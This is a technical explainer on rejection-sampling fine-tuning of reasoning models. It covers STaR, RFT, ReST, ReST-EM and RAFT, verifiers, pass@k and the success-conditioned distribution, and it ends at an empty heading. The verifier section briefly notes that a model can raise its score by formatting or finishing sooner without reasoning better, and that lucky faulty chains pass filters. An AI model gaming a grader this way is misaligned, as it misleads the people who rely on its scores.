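# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with verifiable rewards for reasoning models

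## What is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and what must one know to follow the debate about it?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on its own correct answers. The model writes several solutions to each of many problems, a program discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and training continues on the rest. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer easily. The main alternative is reinforcement learning with the same checking program, which is more complicated, and researchers disagree about how much it adds.

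In one school problem, a bakery fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 38 rolls, and the model must find how many remain. It samples eight solutions, which differ because sampling is random. Three multiply 5 by 12, subtract 38 and get 22. Two stop at 60, one adds instead of subtracting and gets 98, and two subtract incorrectly and get 32. A program compares each final number with the stored answer, 22, and keeps the three correct solutions. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each of those three texts a little more probable as a response to that problem. The other five have no effect on the model. One cycle of sampling, filtering and training over the whole problem set is called a round, and a second round can start from the newly trained model. People need to supply only the problems and their answers, not worked solutions.

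The number of samples per problem varies widely. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes a simple version that samples one solution per problem on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, which left between 4,000 and 7,000 correct solutions depending on the model. *Aryabhata* (2025), on a model for the Indian engineering entrance examination, reports four samples per question. Its developers trained first on questions with all four samples correct, then on harder ones. They saved the questions with no correct samples, which give the method nothing to train on, for reinforcement learning.

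### A model as a policy, and training as imitation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates a response by drawing one token after another. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

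The letter π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning means the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy. A number called the temperature controls how randomly the model samples each token. At temperature 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely one.

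Most of the response to a reasoning problem is a chain of thought, the written intermediate steps that come before the answer. Developers usually ask for it in the prompt. In training, the model mostly imitates this chain, although the checking program normally tests only the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on example responses. It works by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameters θ that make the examples in a dataset D as probable as possible. In practice one minimises the loss

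L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(y | x), summed over the pairs (x, y) in D.

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum. If a model gives the three tokens of a short response the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.36 and contributes −log 0.36, or about 1.02, to the loss. Training lowers this loss by raising the three probabilities. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

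Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps this loss and changes only where D comes from. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes it in three steps: sample n responses per prompt, keep those with the highest reward (typically the correct ones), and maximise the log-likelihood of the kept responses.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call supervised fine-tuning "behavioural cloning". Hong and colleagues point out that a cloned model can only be as good as the policy that produced its data. A model can still learn from its own solutions because the filter removes those with wrong answers. The model in the bakery example is right three times in eight, but every solution in its training set ends in the right answer.

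### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that marks a solution right or wrong. In mathematics it usually compares final answers, so it needs a rule for what counts as the final answer. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a model on puzzles about sets of integers, using a verifier that takes the last integer on an answer line. If there is no such line, it looks for a boxed number, and failing that it takes the last integer anywhere in the text. Only an exact match counts, and a response that reaches the limit of 4,352 tokens scores zero. Such details can affect results, because a model can raise its score by finishing sooner or stating its answer more clearly, without reasoning any better.

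For programs, the verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this method in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers chose to run the code rather than compare it with a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job. The approach extends to whole software projects. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that attempted each repair task ten times. Its developers kept the 6,548 attempts whose changes passed the project's tests, and one pass of training on them raised first-attempt accuracy on a standard benchmark from about 11% to about 20%. Before this training, the model's main fault was badly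 formatted commands, so some of the gain probably comes from better formatting.

A verifier's mark is a coarse measure of a solution's quality. A solution that reaches the right answer through two cancelling errors passes, and a program can pass its tests despite a bug the tests miss. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns that test-based measures depend heavily on the quality of the tests. The filter also discards failed attempts whole, although Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues observe in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) that these attempts may be partly correct and make up a large share of all attempts on hard tasks.

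Verifiers differ from reward models, which are neural networks trained on human preferences to score responses. A reward model can judge qualities for which no simple rule exists, such as politeness or helpfulness, but its scores are estimates.

### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, turns the verifier's mark into a reward r(x, y), for instance 1 for a correct response and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. The aim is to maximise J(θ), the average reward over prompts and over responses that the model itself samples. Policy-gradient methods climb towards that maximum along

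∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ],

where E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the response y more probable. Supervised fine-tuning moves in the same direction for each of its examples. What the policy gradient adds is a weight on each response. A large reward means a large step, and a negative weight means a step the other way, which makes the response less probable.

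Most implementations replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus some baseline. In the bakery example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the average over the eight solutions is 0.375. With that average as the baseline, each of the three correct solutions gets a weight of +0.625 and each of the five wrong ones gets −0.375. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the policy-gradient method at the centre of the dispute, uses a rescaled version of this weight.

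So the wrong solutions, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning ignores, contribute to training here. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that removing the negative examples from a policy-gradient objective leaves a reward-weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. That objective has an upper bound, which makes training on it stable.

The two methods also differ in how old their samples are. The formula is exact only for responses drawn from the current model (on-policy training), so policy-gradient methods keep drawing new samples throughout training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can either draw all its samples at the start and train on them several times, or draw new ones every round. Comparisons between the two methods depend partly on which version the experimenters chose.

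### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that one sampled response to it is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems, so pass@1 on a benchmark is the mean pass rate.

Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems on which their model, Codex, had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these values for more attempts:

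| Pass rate | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Someone who lets Codex try the third problem once will almost certainly conclude that Codex cannot solve it. With a hundred tries, Codex has a fair chance of solving it. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

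An experimenter does not know p and has to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. The obvious course is to put the observed share of correct samples into the formula, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so chance errors in p do not cancel out, and the resulting pass@k comes out too low on average. Their remedy is to draw n samples, at least k of them, count the c correct ones and compute

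pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 of which contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The biased formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and used values of k up to 100.

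Pass@1 measures reliability, or how often a single attempt succeeds, while pass@k at large k measures which problems the model can solve at all. Suppose one model always solves 50 out of 100 problems and never solves the other 50, while another solves each of the 100 half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem the first is still at 50% and the second is above 99%. The second model could become nearly perfect by producing its correct answers more consistently, whereas the first would have to learn to solve problems it currently can't.

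Reliability matters to users because they seldom have a verifier. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. At least one sample passed the tests on 77.5% of problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. Comparisons also depend on sampling temperature. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied samples help when only one has to pass.

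### Names and ancestry

The loop has several overlapping names in the literature. The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where, as Lambert explains, one approximates a complicated distribution by drawing from a simple one and accepting or rejecting each draw. Best-of-N sampling generates and scores responses in the same way as the loop, but gives the user the top-scoring answer without any training.

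RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) originally used a learned reward model instead of a verifier. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) wanted helpful and harmless chat responses, so they scored K responses per prompt and trained on the best one. This keeps one response per prompt even when all K are poor, while a verifier may accept several or none. Xiong and colleagues later used the name RAFT for the version with a verifier and treated it as a synonym for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

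In reinforcement learning and robotics, the usual term is filtered behaviour cloning, which means imitating only the recorded attempts that succeeded. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) ran a robot-control model 30 times on each task and then trained it on its own successes. The attempts can also be someone else's, as in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on the video game StarCraft II. It describes cloning a large set of recorded games and then fine-tuning on the top-tier ones, because filtering from the start would have left too few games to generalise from.

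The abbreviation RFT has three meanings. Chaudhry and Slinko and colleagues use it for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026) it means reinforcement fine-tuning, the rival approach. It is also the name of a specific rejection-sampling recipe that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, one of the best-known along with STaR and ReST-EM.

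The line between supervised and reinforcement learning is partly a matter of vocabulary. Lambert describes rejection sampling as filtered supervised learning, while Xiong and colleagues call it arguably the most basic reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. Qin and Springenberg (2025) express a similar view in the title of their paper, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.

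The loop descends from expert iteration, a method for game playing that Anthony and colleagues introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The expert is a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and a neural network learns to imitate the moves it selects. The network then guides the next search, which becomes stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate. On the board game Hex, expert iteration did better than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, in the same tradition.

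With language models, repeated sampling and a verifier replace the tree search, but they make a weaker expert. A search can find a strong move that the network alone would almost never play. Sampling returns only outputs the model already produces with some probability, and the verifier only chooses among them.

### The two questions in dispute

One question is whether policy-gradient training produces a better model than rejection-sampling fine-tuning when both use the same verifier. Xiong and colleagues found a small gap on three mathematics benchmarks, where average accuracy rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with rejection sampling (RAFT) and to 56.3% with a policy-gradient method (GRPO). Chaudhry found that GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points, a much larger gap relative to the gains from training. In that setting, filtered training on samples drawn once from the base model (the model before either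 kind of training) barely improved its greedy accuracy.

The other question is whether either method makes new problems solvable. Both might only sharpen the model, meaning that they shift probability towards correct responses it could already produce. A higher pass@1, the accuracy of a single sampled attempt, is not enough to tell. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised pass@1 from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference too small to mean much with so few problems. The base model also left almost no problems unsolved, so the test could hardly show whether GRPO makes new ones solvable.

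## How do STaR, RFT and ReST-EM work?

STaR, Yuan et al.'s RFT and ReST-EM follow the same basic loop but differ in which model writes the solutions, how many it writes per problem, what happens to the problems it fails, and which model the training starts from. All three appeared between March 2022 and December 2023, when open models with six or seven billion parameters solved few school word problems without further training. The scores are therefore low by current standards, and the comparisons between them matter more than the absolute numbers.

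### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to teach a model to write good chains of thought without a large collection of human-written ones. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs only a dataset of questions with final answers and about ten worked examples. The worked examples stand in the prompt ahead of each question (few-shot prompting), and the model tends to continue in the same style. One round runs as follows:

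1. The current model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every training question. It decodes greedily, so each question gets one attempt.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, a new prompt includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes another chain. The program keeps this chain if it ends in the correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this step "rationalization".
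4. Training starts again from the original pre-trained model and uses the chains from steps 2 and 3. The hint does not appear in the training data, so a rationalized chain looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. The newly trained model begins the next round. Rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

In the basic loop, a question the model fails adds nothing to the training set, so progress ends once a round brings no newly solved questions. Rationalization addresses this by showing the model the correct answer so that it can reason backwards. For example, in a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct among five options. The model then only has to explain why groceries would be in a cart at that point. The ordinary step samples a chain r from p(r | x), while rationalization samples it from p(r | x, y),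 where y is the correct answer. Good chains may be much more common in the second distribution.

Zelikman and colleagues also relate the loop to the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0. STaR departs from the exact formula by using greedy decoding, which explores only the chain built from the most likely token at each step, and by taking many training steps on the same batch of samples.

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. One task was adding numbers with up to five digits. With few-shot prompting, the model got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. With rationalization the model learned several lengths at once, whereas without it the model did poorly on sums of one length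 until it had mastered the length below.

The other two datasets were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and the school word problems of GSM8K:

| Method, all with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with chains of thought | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
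| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with rationalization came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger. Accuracy was 3.7 points higher with rationalization, which supplied reasoning chains for 8.5% of the training questions. These scores are somewhat inflated because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result.

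Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K. It supplied chains for only 0.5% of the training problems, and the gain of 0.6 points was about eight of the 1,319 test problems. The run with rationalization also lasted 46 rounds instead of 36. A hint helps only when the model can construct a path to the answer, and GPT-J probably could not do this for most multi-step problems.

The prompt format had effects of similar size. When the fine-tuning data left out the worked examples, CommonsenseQA accuracy was 60.9% without rationalization and 69.9% with it. Rationalization therefore added nine points without the worked examples but fewer than four with them, so its benefit depends a good deal on the rest of the training setup.

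STaR can train on bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, especially with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses on 100 five-option questions will get about 20 right, and all 20 chains will pass the filter, however poor they are. Zelikman and colleagues found accepted chains that merely restated the question as if that were an argument. They got more encouraging results from a small human evaluation of 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training. Crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's chains.

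As an alternative to rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more often and at a higher temperature, which gives the model several attempts at a hard problem. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 produced worse models than greedy decoding alone, because more of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning. The method also needs a model that already succeeds more often than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

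Many later methods build on STaR. *RL-STaR* (2024), a theoretical analysis of the method, lists several, including V-STaR, which trains a separate verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, and rStar-Math, which reports strong results with small models. Researchers still use the original STaR as a baseline, as in *EpiCaR* (2026), which associates it with worse calibration, meaning a poorer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

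### Yuan et al.'s RFT

GSM8K comes with human-written solutions, but Zelikman and colleagues compared STaR only with prompting and with training on bare answers. They could not tell whether a model's own solutions add anything once it has learned from the human ones. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, took up that case. Their recipe has a single round:

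1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the roughly 7,500 human solutions in the GSM8K training set.
2. Sample k solutions per training question from this fine-tuned model, at temperature 0.7. The main experiments use k = 100.
3. Discard solutions with a wrong final answer, and also those in which a program finds a miscalculation.
4. Extract the list of equations from each remaining solution, and keep one solution for each distinct list.
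5. Add the survivors to the human solutions, and fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the combined set.

Step 4 removes solutions that differ only in wording. In the bakery example, all three correct solutions multiply 5 by 12 and subtract 38, so if they write the equations in the same way, the program keeps only one. When several solutions have the same list of equations, it keeps the one whose text differs most from the other solutions it keeps. Solutions that differ only in the order of terms, such as 5 × 12 and 12 × 5, count as distinct. Yuan and colleagues did this deliberately, because a model that sees one solution per problem has little chance to learn that such orders are interchangeable.

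They tested the recipe on LLaMA and LLaMA 2, two families of open models from Meta. The middle column below shows results from training on the human solutions and the model's own. The last column shows results from training on the human solutions and a pool of solutions from four models, the 7B (seven billion parameter) and 13B versions of both families.

| Model | Human solutions only | With own samples | With pooled samples |
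|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 59.3% | – | 59.0% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 63.2% | – | 62.3% |

Adding their own samples to the human solutions raised the four smaller models' scores by about five or six points. The questions did not change, so the gain came from training on more solutions to the same questions.

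Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to the number of distinct solutions. A hundred samples per question from the fine-tuned LLaMA 7B gave 53 correct solutions on average, but only about five distinct ones. When they kept the duplicates, the training set grew from about 47,000 examples to 400,000, and three of the four smaller models did slightly worse. Returns also fall with more samples per question, since new samples increasingly repeat old equations. LLaMA 2 7B reached 43.4% with one sample per question, 45.3% with twelve and 47.5% with a hundred.

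Pooling raised the number of distinct solutions per question to almost 13, and LLaMA 7B gained a further 7.6 points. Part of that gain may come from distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output, rather than from variety, because most of the pool came from models stronger than LLaMA 7B. LLaMA 2 13B, the strongest contributor, gained only 0.6 points from the pool. The name RFT later came to include outright distillation. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines the method with samples from a teacher model such as GPT-4.

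Solutions with distinct equations can still contain faulty reasoning. In one printed example, a language class has 8 students. Another 8 join, a quarter of the newcomers drop out, and 2 more students leave, so 12 remain. One accepted solution instead subtracts a quarter of all 16 students and omits the 2 who left later, but it also reaches 12 and then the correct final answer. Another adds ten students twice and still ends at the right number. The filter passed both solutions because each calculation is arithmetically correct, and deduplication kept both because their equations were unusual. Yuan and colleagues nonetheless judged the filtered solutions to be similar in quality to human ones.

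The gains shrank as the models improved. LLaMA 33B did not improve when trained on its own samples, and the 65B and 70B models did slightly worse when trained on the pool than when trained on human solutions alone. Adding samples from LLaMA 33B to the pool raised the 70B model to 64.8%, a gain of 1.6 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a better pre-trained model learns less from such data, and they conclude that better pre-training matters more than the fine-tuning recipe.

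The failure at 33B may also come partly from sampling settings that suited the smaller models. Of 100 samples per question, the fine-tuned LLaMA 33B got 89 right but produced fewer than three distinct solutions, apparently because it had memorised the human-written ones. At temperature 1.0 it produced nearly five, about as many as the smaller models. Yuan and colleagues report no results for a model trained on those more varied samples.

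For a 7B model, the recipe took about 10 GPU hours for sampling and about 9 for training on the largest pool, compared with 82,000 for pre-training LLaMA 7B.

### ReST

In the same month, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, described a related loop for machine translation. No program can mark a translation right or wrong, so they used a reward model instead of a verifier. ReST starts from a model trained on human translations and has two nested loops:

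1. **Grow.** The current model writes many translations of each source sentence. These join the human translations in one dataset, and the reward model scores everything.
2. **Improve.** Training continues from the current model on the translations that score above a threshold.
3. The threshold rises, for instance from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, and the Improve step repeats on the smaller and better set that remains. Each repetition continues from the last model at a lower learning rate.
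4. The final model begins the next Grow step.

Sampling takes the most compute, and the inner loop reuses each set of samples for several training steps. On a German–English benchmark, the model trained on human translations had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step without filtering raised this to 71.9, and four Improve steps on the same samples raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step with three Improve steps reached 83.1. The filter therefore contributed much more than the extra data. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement-learning losses in the Improve step, but the ordinary supervised loss worked best.

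PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the most common policy-gradient method for language models, scored 71.6 with a similar amount of training data, about level with the unfiltered version of ReST. These scores can overstate an improvement because they come from the same reward model that selected the training data. Human raters did prefer ReST's translations to those of the supervised model.

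### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, adapted ReST to problems with a verifier. A verifier's reward is either 0 or 1, so every threshold between the two selects the same solutions and the series of rising thresholds has no purpose. What remains is close to STaR, with many samples in place of one greedy attempt:

1. **Generate.** The current model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 programs for each coding problem, at temperature 0.7. Worked examples in the prompt show the format.
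2. The verifier discards the wrong solutions.
3. At most 10 correct solutions per problem go into the training set.
4. **Improve.** Training starts from the base model and maximises the likelihood of these solutions, until performance on held-out validation problems stops improving.
5. The new model generates the next round's solutions.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates two steps in a similar way.

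The cap in step 3 keeps easy problems from dominating the training set. A problem with a pass rate of 0.9 yields about 29 correct solutions out of 32, while one with a pass rate of 0.1 yields about 3. The cap reduces the easy problem's share from about nine times as many training examples as the hard one to roughly three times as many.

Repeated sampling also partly replaces rationalization in STaR, because it can find correct solutions to hard problems without hints. A problem with a pass rate of only 0.02 has a 48% chance of at least one correct solution in 32 attempts. Singh and colleagues tried hints in preliminary experiments but dropped them because they substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had reported almost the same problem with sampling at higher temperatures. Sampling probably causes less of this problem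 with stronger models, which reach more of their correct answers by valid steps. GPT-J, the model used in STaR, solved about 3% of GSM8K problems, so a large share of the extra correct answers it produced at random would have been lucky.

The experiments used several sizes of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time. The datasets were MATH, with 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, and the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342 coding problems and their tests. On MATH, test accuracy improved by 5.9 points for the small model and 6.3 for the large one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points.

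Singh and colleagues found that the larger model gained slightly more, and they present this as the opposite of the trend Yuan and colleagues found. But differences of less than one point between two model sizes are weak evidence. Singh and colleagues' set-up also favoured larger models more. MATH left more room for improvement than GSM8K, and PaLM 2 had not first trained on human solutions to the same problems, whereas LLaMA 33B had, which seems to have made its solutions less varied.

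#### Model-written against human-written solutions

On both datasets, training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones, especially for the large model. But each problem had up to ten model solutions and usually only one human solution. To control for this difference, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems with at least one correct model solution. They trained one model on one human solution per problem and another on one randomly chosen model solution per problem. The second model still did better, and its lead grew with more solutions per problem and more rounds.

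The number of solutions cannot explain this result, so the cause must be something about the solutions themselves. Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would produce anyway. But a model does not necessarily learn best from its own solutions. When they trained the small PaLM 2 on the large model's solutions, it did better than when trained on its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the problems.

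#### How many rounds

Accuracy rose steadily with every round on the training problems but not on new ones. On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds added a little. On APPS, the second round made the model worse on both the APPS test problems and HumanEval. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model fits its training problems too closely. APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH, so a model trained on it would probably overfit sooner.

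They also tested whether several rounds work better than a single large one. The large PaLM 2 reached 41% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while one round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. New rounds therefore seem to help beyond the extra data, which would make sense if a better model writes better solutions and solves more of the problems. But the margin is small, and each figure appears to come from a single training run. In another experiment, a model trained on 4,000 MATH problems scored slightly below one trained on 2,000. Singh and colleagues attributed this to chance variation, but the runs were too expensive to repeat.

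#### Restarting from the base model

ReST trains each new model from the last one, while ReST-EM restarts from the base model every round. Restarting means progress carries over only through the training data, and small distortions in the model's parameters cannot build up. When Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on coding, accuracy on APPS was similar, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, which was not used in training. Continuing from the last model seems to tie the new one more closely to the style of problem it trains on.

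In other tests of transfer, the models trained on MATH or APPS showed no major losses on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. On a 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam, the large model trained on MATH outscored every other model in the comparison except GPT-4.

#### The pass@k curves

Singh and colleagues also measured pass@k for the large model to see whether training had narrowed the range of solutions it produced. The trained model beat the base model at every k they tested, and the gap was usually largest at k = 1. With majority voting over 64 samples per problem, the trained model scored 48.8% on MATH and the base model scored 44.0%.

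The trained model's lead was largest for single attempts, which suggests that much of the benefit came from solving problems more reliably. If that were the only benefit, the two curves should eventually meet as k grows, but they had not met within the range tested. Training may have made some new problems solvable, or the base model might have solved the same problems given many more attempts. Both models also sampled at temperature 1.0, which may not have been the best setting for the base model at every k.

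Singh and colleagues grouped MATH problems by the base model's pass rate and found that ReST-EM improved results in every group, with the largest gains on problems with pass rates between 25% and 75%. They acknowledge that the trained model's pass@1 may still be lower than the pass@k reached with enough samples, so the model may still fail on a single attempt at problems it can sometimes solve.

*ReST-RL* (2025), a later descendant of these methods, uses policy gradients instead of imitation for part of its training loop. It uses rewards to choose promising partial solutions, samples new endings for them, and trains on these with a form of GRPO. It did better than plain GRPO on coding benchmarks.

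### RAFT

RAFT, Dong and colleagues' method for chat models, continues training the current model in each round. A round takes a new batch of 2,048 prompts, samples 8 to 32 responses to each, and trains on the best one. Because the samples come from a recent version of the model, RAFT is closer to on-policy training than the other procedures. It needed 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 samples per prompt, and 15 to 18 with 8. RAFT raised the average reward of a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B from 0.77 to 2.29, while the best PPO baseline reached 2.08. The PPO runs updated only a small set of added parameters to save memory, so the two methods did not train under equal conditions.

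### The procedures side by side

Yuan et al.'s RFT uses a fine-tuned model to write solutions, then trains a model that has not been fine-tuned in the last step. Singh and colleagues list RFT among the methods that do not start from a fine-tuned model, which is true only of the model being trained, so the table below lists the two models separately.

| Procedure | Who samples | Samples per prompt | Where training starts | Rounds | Hints |
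|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Current model, with worked examples in the prompt | 1, greedy | Original model | Until accuracy levels off (16 on addition, 36–46 on GSM8K) | Yes, for failed problems |
| Yuan et al.'s RFT | Model fine-tuned on human solutions, or several such models | Up to 100 per model | Original model | 1 | No |
| ReST | Current model, initially trained on human translations | Many (16 million samples in all per Grow step on the German–English data) | Last model | 1–2 Grow steps, each with several Improve steps | No |
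| ReST-EM | Current model, with worked examples in the prompt | 32 (MATH) or 64 (APPS), at most 10 kept | Original model | Up to 3 on MATH; the first was best on APPS | No |
| RAFT | Current model, initially fine-tuned on preferred responses | 8–32, best one kept | Last model | About 10–18 | No |

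## Why does training on its own correct answers improve a model?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on solutions it generated itself, so the model could already have written everything in the training set. STaR, Yuan et al.'s RFT and ReST-EM all raised accuracy this way. These gains are surprising because imitation normally helps when the teacher knows more than the learner, and here the teacher and learner are the same model.

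The new information comes from the verifier, which changes the distribution of solutions the model trains on by filtering them, but the amount is small. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2025) points out that a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit on average, however long the solution. If 6% of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, a mark carries about a third of a bit on average, because most marks are "wrong" and therefore unsurprising. A "right" mark is rarer and so carries more, about 4.1 bits, but the model has to write about 17 solutions, on average, to get one.

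### The success-conditioned distribution

Suppose a model reaches the right answer to some problem in two ways. It follows path A with probability 0.05 and path B with probability 0.01, and the remaining 0.94 goes to wrong solutions. The pass rate p is 0.06. If it samples many solutions and a verifier discards the wrong ones, the rest follow the success-conditioned distribution

q(y | x) = π(y | x) · 1[y is correct] / p,

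where 1[y is correct] equals 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by p makes the probabilities sum to one again. Path A now has probability 0.05/0.06, or 0.83, and path B has 0.17.

Path A is five times as likely as path B before and after filtering, because the verifier gives them the same score. Conditioning on success therefore does not favour the shorter or more elegant path.

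The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖π) = Σ q log(q/π), is the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. Every correct response has q/π = 1/p, so the divergence here is log(1/p). For p = 0.06, that is about 2.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 4.1 bits, the same amount of information that a "right" mark provides. The model has to move further on harder problems, because the divergence rises from 0.7 nats at a pass rate of 0.5 to 6.9 nats at 0.001.

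The filter accepts or rejects whole solutions, but the model learns to predict single tokens. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) therefore analyses the method token by token. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each next token by the chance of success after that token, divided by the chance of success before it. Suppose 6% of the model's solutions are correct, 10% open with a substitution, and half of those that open this way reach the right answer. The chance of success rises from 0.06 before the opening to 0.5 after it, so the opening's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.83. The substitution gains probability because it is more common among correct solutions than among all solutions, so nobody has to mark it as a good step.

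Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, and measures the gain at each point in a text by "action-influence", the variance of the success probability across the possible next tokens divided by the square of its mean. This ratio equals the relative gain from choosing the next token by the new policy and then continuing with the old one. It also equals the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies at that point, so the model changes a lot only where its choice of token matters a good deal. Because the gain equals the divergence, one can estimate it by comparing the two policies on the solutions already collected, without generating or grading new ones.

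If we treat a whole solution as one choice, the formula gives a relative gain of (1 − p)/p, which is 15.7 for p = 0.06. This takes the pass rate from 0.06 to 1, which agrees with the definition, since q contains no wrong solutions.

The gain can also be tiny when success depends on luck. In Russo's example, a player chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who picks at random wins half the time, and 50.5% of those wins come from the better arm. A player who imitates the winning pulls therefore wins with probability 0.50005, which closes only 1% of the gap between picking at random and always choosing the better arm. This problem does not arise with a mathematics verifier, which always gives the same text the same mark. It could arise for an agent whose tests or surroundings behave unpredictably, because some of its attempts would then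 succeed by chance.

### The derivation by expectation-maximization

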